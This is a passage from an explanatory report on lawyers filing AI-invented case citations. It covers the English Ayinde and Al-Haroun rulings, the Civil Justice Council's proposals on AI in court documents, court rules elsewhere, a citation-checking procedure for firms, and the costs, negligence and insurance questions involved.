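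Law firms could still use sampling to measure how well they check citations. Someone who hadn't worked on the briefs could recheck 300 citations chosen at random from the past year's filings. If all 300 were sound, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the year's citations were bad. The firm would still have to look up every citation in its next brief.

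## England's proposed rules on AI in court documents, and the alternatives

Courts have to decide what to require of every lawyer who files a document. In May 2025, the High Court heard together two cases in which lawyers had put invented authorities before judges. Its ruling is the leading English decision on AI errors.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) begins with a housing dispute. Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist, one of them with the reference number of a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to house people during a review, although the statute uses the word "may".

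Nobody has established where the five cases came from. Forey denied using AI for research, then said she might have relied on AI summaries in Google results without realising it. She had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice. The court thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The judges did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because these could not examine how others had trained and supervised her.

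In February 2025, the council's solicitor had warned Haringey Law Centre, the charity representing Ayinde, about the false citations. The centre did not normally check the citations of the barristers it hired. Its solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, approved a reply drafted by Forey that dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors". He asked only for "I" and "me" to be changed to "we". A judge had earlier ordered Forey and the centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

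In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. He did legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, used it without checking it. Of the 45 citations they put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One of these was presented as a decision by Mrs Justice Dias, the judge they sent it to. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application, but apparently did not mention the fake cases. The High Court found it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

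The court referred Forey, Amadigwe and Hussain to their regulators. It gave little weight to the possibility that Forey lacked access to a paid database, because the National Archives publishes judgments online for free. It also rejected a tribunal's suggestion that people can make AI research materially safer by telling the tool not to answer when unsure. The judges wrote that what matters is checking the output against an authoritative source.

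The judges told the profession's leaders that guidance had not worked. Managing partners and heads of chambers (the offices that barristers share) must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that lawyers understand and meet their duties, and courts in similar hearings will ask whether those leaders did so. The judges did not specify the measures, so small firms may be able to do less than large ones, but a firm could also try to satisfy the court with another policy document. False citations got through at Butler Snow despite its written policy and AI committee.

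### What the Civil Justice Council proposed

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, set up a working group on AI in January 2025, before the *Ayinde* hearing. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), treated each type of document separately. The final report followed on 29 October with 15 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). None is in force, because the committee that writes the civil procedure rules has to consider them first. Gowling WLG thinks changes could come in April.

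| Document | Interim report, February 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleadings and skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's argument) | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | Same |
| Trial witness statements | Lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content, including by rephrasing it | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
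| Other witness statements | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | Same declaration as for trial, except for procedural statements that lawyers prepare and sign |
| Expert reports | Expert explains any AI use beyond tasks such as transcription, and names the tools | Expert declares AI use that generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail for others to test it |
| Disclosure lists (documents a party hands over) | Nothing new | Nothing new, subject to a separate review |

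The council had two reasons for not asking lawyers to declare AI use in their own arguments. First, lawyers already answer to the court and to a regulator for what they file. Second, ordinary legal software now includes AI, so it is becoming hard to say when a lawyer has used it, and a declaration could lead to disputes about what counts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) adds that the rules should make clear that a specific lawyer, rather than just a firm, takes responsibility.

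Naming a lawyer on a document gives the court someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checked the document. Mason's name was on the Chicago brief because his assistant used a template with his signature. The proposal would do more if it required the named lawyer to be someone who did or supervised the work, as Cushing advised firms.

The council wrote that it knew of no dispute over AI in disclosure that had needed a court's intervention, and relied on anecdotal evidence that parties were cooperating. That was a reasonable basis for waiting in February, but such disputes may reach England too, given the Californian arguments over prompts and error rates.

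Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses Regarding Use Of AI* (2026) reports that respondents to the consultation broadly agreed lawyers' drafting needed no new rules. They disagreed about witness statements. Some worried that AI tools would "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). But many of the concerns overlap with existing rules, since witnesses already sign a statement of truth and face cross-examination. Respondents also warned that rules about particular tools would cause costly side disputes. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, told New Law Journal that training and good governance "must work alongside new rules on transparency".

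The working group's remit excluded unrepresented litigants. This is a large gap because they account for most of the known US cases in Charlotin's database. The final report calls for urgent work on guidance for them. Its proposed practice direction, an official supplement to the court rules, would cover them as well as lawyers, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026).

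### Why evidence faces stricter rules than argument

What a witness remembers is harder to check than a case citation, which anyone can look up, because the witness is the only source. Suppose a driver tells her solicitor, "I think the light was red", and an AI tool edits this to "The light was red". Searching a database would not uncover the change, and by the trial the driver may have read the stronger version so often that she believes it.

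The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The facts are the employee's own, but the assistant may emphasise some events over others or make a possible cause sound certain. Proofreading for obvious mistakes would not show whether it had done so.

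An English court has already had to weigh witness statements prepared with AI. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes *Godwin v Godwin*, a 2026 dispute between brothers. Two witnesses said they had written their own first drafts and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. They did not give the court those drafts, so the judge could not compare them with the final statements and gave the statements less weight. If the witnesses were telling the truth, keeping the drafts would probably have prevented this.

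Solicitors have always rewritten their clients' words, and an AI tool may distort them no more than a solicitor does. But English rules already restrict solicitors too. Statements should be in the witness's own words where practicable, and for trials in the specialist business courts, a lawyer's draft should not go beyond the record of what the witness said.

The stronger objection concerns the word "influence". The final report defines it as use of an AI tool that affects the "selection, analysis, development or evaluation" of the content without producing it. Lewis Silkin points out that this could cover sensible uses such as putting raw evidence in date order. The final report also moves the declaration from the lawyer to the witness, who may not know what software the solicitor used before the interview. Such a witness would be signing on trust, much as Cranford did. The council wants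 the rules to list the activities that count, and the proposal is hard to judge without that list.

Experts may use AI because their evidence rests on a method that others can test if they know what it is. In a 2025 survey by Bond Solon, a training company, 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in their expert witness work. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may differ. A family court case, *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), shows why a vague disclosure is not enough. The expert described AI as an administrative tool and said she had verified everything. But her evidence contained the tool's comments on its own draft, including a remark that the new version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge could not place significant weight on her evidence.

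### Other rules and what they make people do

Courts elsewhere have tried or considered stricter rules for legal argument. These rules differ mainly in whether they require a step that another person can check.

Florida adopted a rule in 2026 that requires verification that cited authorities exist and are accurately cited. This leaves less room for argument than Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry". A lawyer can claim that three rounds of AI review were reasonable, but would find it much harder to claim to have verified a case nobody had looked up. But a lawyer who ignores Rule 11 can ignore Florida's rule too, and the judge still has to look up the cases to find out. If "accurately cited" covers only names, numbers and quotations, the rule also would not require checking whether a real case supports the argument.

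Many US judges have instead issued standing orders on disclosing AI use, which apply to every case they handle. The Civil Justice Council quotes one by José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania. His order requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing to name the tool, explain how they used it, identify the parts it generated and certify that they verified every citation. The federal court for northern Texas requires only a notice on the first page, unless the judge asks for details.

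Disclosure to a court, like disclosure inside a firm, can help readers decide where to look, but it depends on honesty. It also becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI, because when most briefs carry a notice, a judge can't use it to tell which ones to worry about. A notice also doesn't ensure that anyone reads the cited cases. Solicitors Journal's *Can artificial intelligence be trusted for legal research?* describes a Canadian lawyer who apparently relied on an AI tool designed for immigration cases and cited fake decisions in a court that requires lawyers to declare AI use. Arteaga's requirement to verify every citation is the part most likely to prevent errors, and it would be just as useful for briefs written without AI.

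In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed that lawyers certify for every brief either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed the generated text for accuracy. Lawyers objected that existing rules already covered this, and the court dropped the plan in June 2024. A certificate might have made some lawyers pause, since they would have had to state that the review had been done. But it probably would not have stopped Hersh, who was slow to admit using AI and might well have certified falsely. A false certificate would have given the court clearer proof of dishonesty, but only after it had received the brief.

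Courts can require parties to attach the cases they cite. Nobody can download a non-existent judgment from an official database, and a missing attachment is easy to spot. Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom* reports that in *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), a tribunal ordered an appellant to attach full judgments to his next skeleton argument, use direct quotations and state that each reference had been checked. A Mississippi judge adopted a similar procedure for his own staff. But lawyers can attach a case without reading it, or attach a fake one, as in *Mata*. A court can reduce both problems by requiring a link to an official copy with the relevant passage marked, because somebody then has to find the passage in a real judgment.

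Paywalls are less of an obstacle in England, where judgments are often free online. Parties already prepare bundles of authorities for many hearings, so the main change would be to require the copies earlier. Forey's false citations were in the document that started Ayinde's case, and the council's solicitor had to ask for the missing decisions.

Bans are the simplest rules to state. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, forbids lawyers and unrepresented litigants from using AI to prepare filings, with an exception for legal and internet search engines. New South Wales, in Australia, has a narrower rule that requires witnesses to state that AI did not generate their evidence, but lets lawyers use AI for written submissions if they verify the citations. A complete ban would prevent AI errors if everyone obeyed it, but Goldberg Segalla's ban did not stop Malaty, and judges have no reliable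 way to detect a breach. Search engines now produce AI summaries, so Newman's exception may allow the kind of material that Forey said could have misled her.

A requirement to attach marked copies therefore adds the most protection against false citations. It exposes invented cases without anyone having to establish whether the lawyer used AI, and it makes misquotations easier to find. The other rules mostly require a second promise on top of the one a lawyer already makes by signing. The council's lighter approach is easier to defend as a judgment about disclosure than as a way to prevent false citations, because the court in *Ayinde* had already found that existing duties and guidance were not working well enough.

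### A working procedure for a firm

A firm does not have to wait for a rule. The following procedure puts the full check after the last substantial edit and makes one named person responsible for it:

1. The drafter opens each case before citing it and enters it in a table, with the point it supports and a link to the relevant passage. The table also shows which citations came from an AI tool.
2. The supervising lawyer lists the cases she expects to find, then reads the draft for its argument. She can add or change authorities at this stage, with or without AI.
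3. The firm freezes the text. From this point, nobody runs the document through an AI tool that can rewrite it.
4. A named checker who did not write the draft opens every source in an official or commercial database, not from the drafter's copies. The checker confirms that it exists, is quoted correctly, supports the point and is still good law. An automated checker can run first, to show which citations to open first.
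5. The signing lawyer reads the few cases on which the argument depends, looks through the checker's notes and signs.
6. If anyone changes the text after the check, the checker reviews every changed sentence that cites or describes a source.

The firm keeps the table with the checker's name, the date, the document version and any correction. If the checker finds an invented case, the draft goes back to the drafter, because the other cases in it probably need more than a quick correction. If an opponent or judge finds one after filing, the firm rechecks the whole document before replying, which could have prevented K&L Gates' second faulty brief.

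The table would also help the firm explain to a judge how it prepared the brief, and help a managing partner show that the firm had taken the measures *Ayinde* calls for. But it needs to record what the checker found, because a column of ticks that someone fills in at the end of the day is no better evidence of checking than a signature.

No one appears to have tested this exact procedure. The drafter also has to record the passage, so that the checker doesn't do all the work. In a solo practice, one person has to do both jobs, and could check against the official text the next day or pay an outside lawyer for an hour or two on the most important cases.

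### What the check costs

Suppose a brief has 60 citations and takes 40 hours to research and draft without AI. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, AI raised law students' productivity by 50% to 130% on most tasks. If the whole gain came as saved time, the brief would take about 17 to 27 hours, a saving of roughly 13 to 23 hours. This is a rough guide, because a real brief is longer and harder than the students' assignments.

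If checking a citation takes ten minutes on average, checking all of them takes ten hours. Keeping the table adds one hour, and the signing lawyer needs two more to read six central cases at 20 minutes each, for a total of 13 hours. Some citations take two minutes and others an hour, so the next table also gives the result for averages of five and 20 minutes.

| Average minutes per citation | Total checking time | Net result if AI saves 13 hours | Net result if AI saves 23 hours |
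|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 5 hours saved | 15 hours saved |
| 10 | 13 hours | No change | 10 hours saved |
| 20 | 23 hours | 10 hours lost | No change |

The firm does slightly worse in money than in hours because part of the check takes a senior lawyer's time. At £200 an hour for the drafter and checker and £400 for the signer, the 13 hours cost £3,000. If AI saves 13 hours of drafting, worth £2,600, the firm loses £400. If it saves 23 hours, worth £4,600, the firm gains £1,600. Both results are before paying for the software.

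But this calculation counts the whole check as a cost of AI, which is fair only for a firm that did not check its briefs before using AI. A careful firm would have spent much of that £3,000 anyway. Its extra cost is the work of replacing bad citations. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, a draft with 60 citations would contain about four invented cases. If each takes an hour to replace, that costs £800, and AI still saves the firm £1,800 to £3,800. Correcting misstated holdings would reduce the saving further, but a tool with a good legal database should invent fewer cases.

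AI therefore saves money most clearly when a document cites few authorities or the lawyer already knows the cases. It saves least on unfamiliar questions with many obscure citations, where lawyers may be most tempted to use it. If a firm finds AI profitable only when it skips the check, the saving isn't real, because the firm is comparing unchecked work with work that met the firm's duties.

Some firms may still make that comparison. If skipping the check saves £3,000 and a penalty would cost £50,000, skipping it saves money on average as long as the chance of a penalty is below 6%. Few firms would think the chance is higher than that. This helps explain why courts also refer lawyers to regulators, and why the High Court wrote that public criticism alone will rarely be enough. The calculation also leaves out the client, who may lose the case.

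### Which mistakes count as negligence

A client who sues an English lawyer for negligence must prove that the lawyer fell below the standard of a reasonably competent one, and that this caused a loss. The standard allows some error. A lawyer who concedes a weak point, or chooses one reasonable reading of an unclear decision, is not negligent just because a judge later disagrees.

A lawyer who cites an invented case can hardly ever claim to have taken reasonable care, because a short search would have exposed it. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, describes misleading a court with unchecked AI output as "incompetent and grossly negligent" in its guidance, even when unintentional. The judge who first dealt with Forey thought it would have been negligent for her to use AI text without checking it, but he could not determine whether she had done so.

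Omissions are harder to judge. If an AI tool omits a decision that defeats the client's case, the question is whether a competent lawyer's ordinary research would have found it. A lawyer who also searched a good database and read the standard textbook has a reasonable defence, but one who asked only a chatbot probably does not. The same reasoning could eventually count against lawyers who refuse to use AI, if most competent lawyers were using a cheap, reliable tool that would have found the decision.

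Lawyers can sometimes reasonably rely on other people too. English courts generally allow solicitors to rely on a suitable barrister's advice unless it is obviously wrong. This is less safe after *Ayinde*, because lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research also have a duty to check it. Amadigwe's position was much weaker after the council's solicitor told him that the cases could not be found. Hussain's was weak from the start because he relied on his client, who was not a lawyer.

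Careful people also make small slips. The High Court's summary of *Mata* describes a $5,000 penalty on each of two lawyers and on their firm, but Castel imposed a single joint fine. The Civil Justice Council's interim report quotes *Ayinde* but cites paragraph 2 instead of paragraph 5. A lawyer who made similar slips in a brief would embarrass the firm, but the client would struggle to prove any loss.

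Proving a loss is often difficult even when the error is serious. The council had housed Ayinde before the hearing about the false citations, so the citations may have caused him no loss. The court could still order his lawyers to pay the council, because that kind of order covers the opponent's wasted costs.

English law on AI and negligence is still developing. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has consulted on a draft statement on liability for harm caused by AI. In *Lawyers using AI*, Pratt (2026) considers the draft alongside the Civil Justice Council's proposals.

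### How insurers have responded

US insurers have more freedom to exclude AI errors than insurers in England. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, intended for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from US general liability policies became available in January 2026. That wording matters less to lawyers, because general liability policies usually exclude professional mistakes anyway. A broad exclusion in a professional policy would be much more serious, since it could leave a firm uninsured for an ordinary research error because a lawyer had used an AI search. The availability of these exclusions does not show how many law firms have accepted them.

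Solicitors in England must carry insurance on minimum terms set by their regulator, and insurers may exclude only the risks that those terms allow. An insurer worried about AI can charge more, make the firm pay a larger share of each claim or ask questions before offering cover, but it can't refuse to cover negligent research because AI was involved. This protects clients, who had no say in how the lawyer did the research. But if insurers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, careful firms may pay higher premiums because of the careless firms' claims.

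Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) argues that the council's approach should reassure insurers. This is plausible because a new declaration on every pleading would have given lawyers another way to break the rules. But the claim is a law firm's prediction, not evidence that premiums have fallen or insurers have changed their terms.

Insured lawyers also bear part of the cost themselves, because policies commonly exclude fines and other penalties. Feldman, for example, might have to pay the $38,877.59 himself even if an insurer covered a claim by Affable. To price the risk, an insurer could ask to see the checking records for a few recent briefs. Asking whether the firm has an AI policy would be less informative, since Goldberg Segalla and Butler Snow would both have answered yes.
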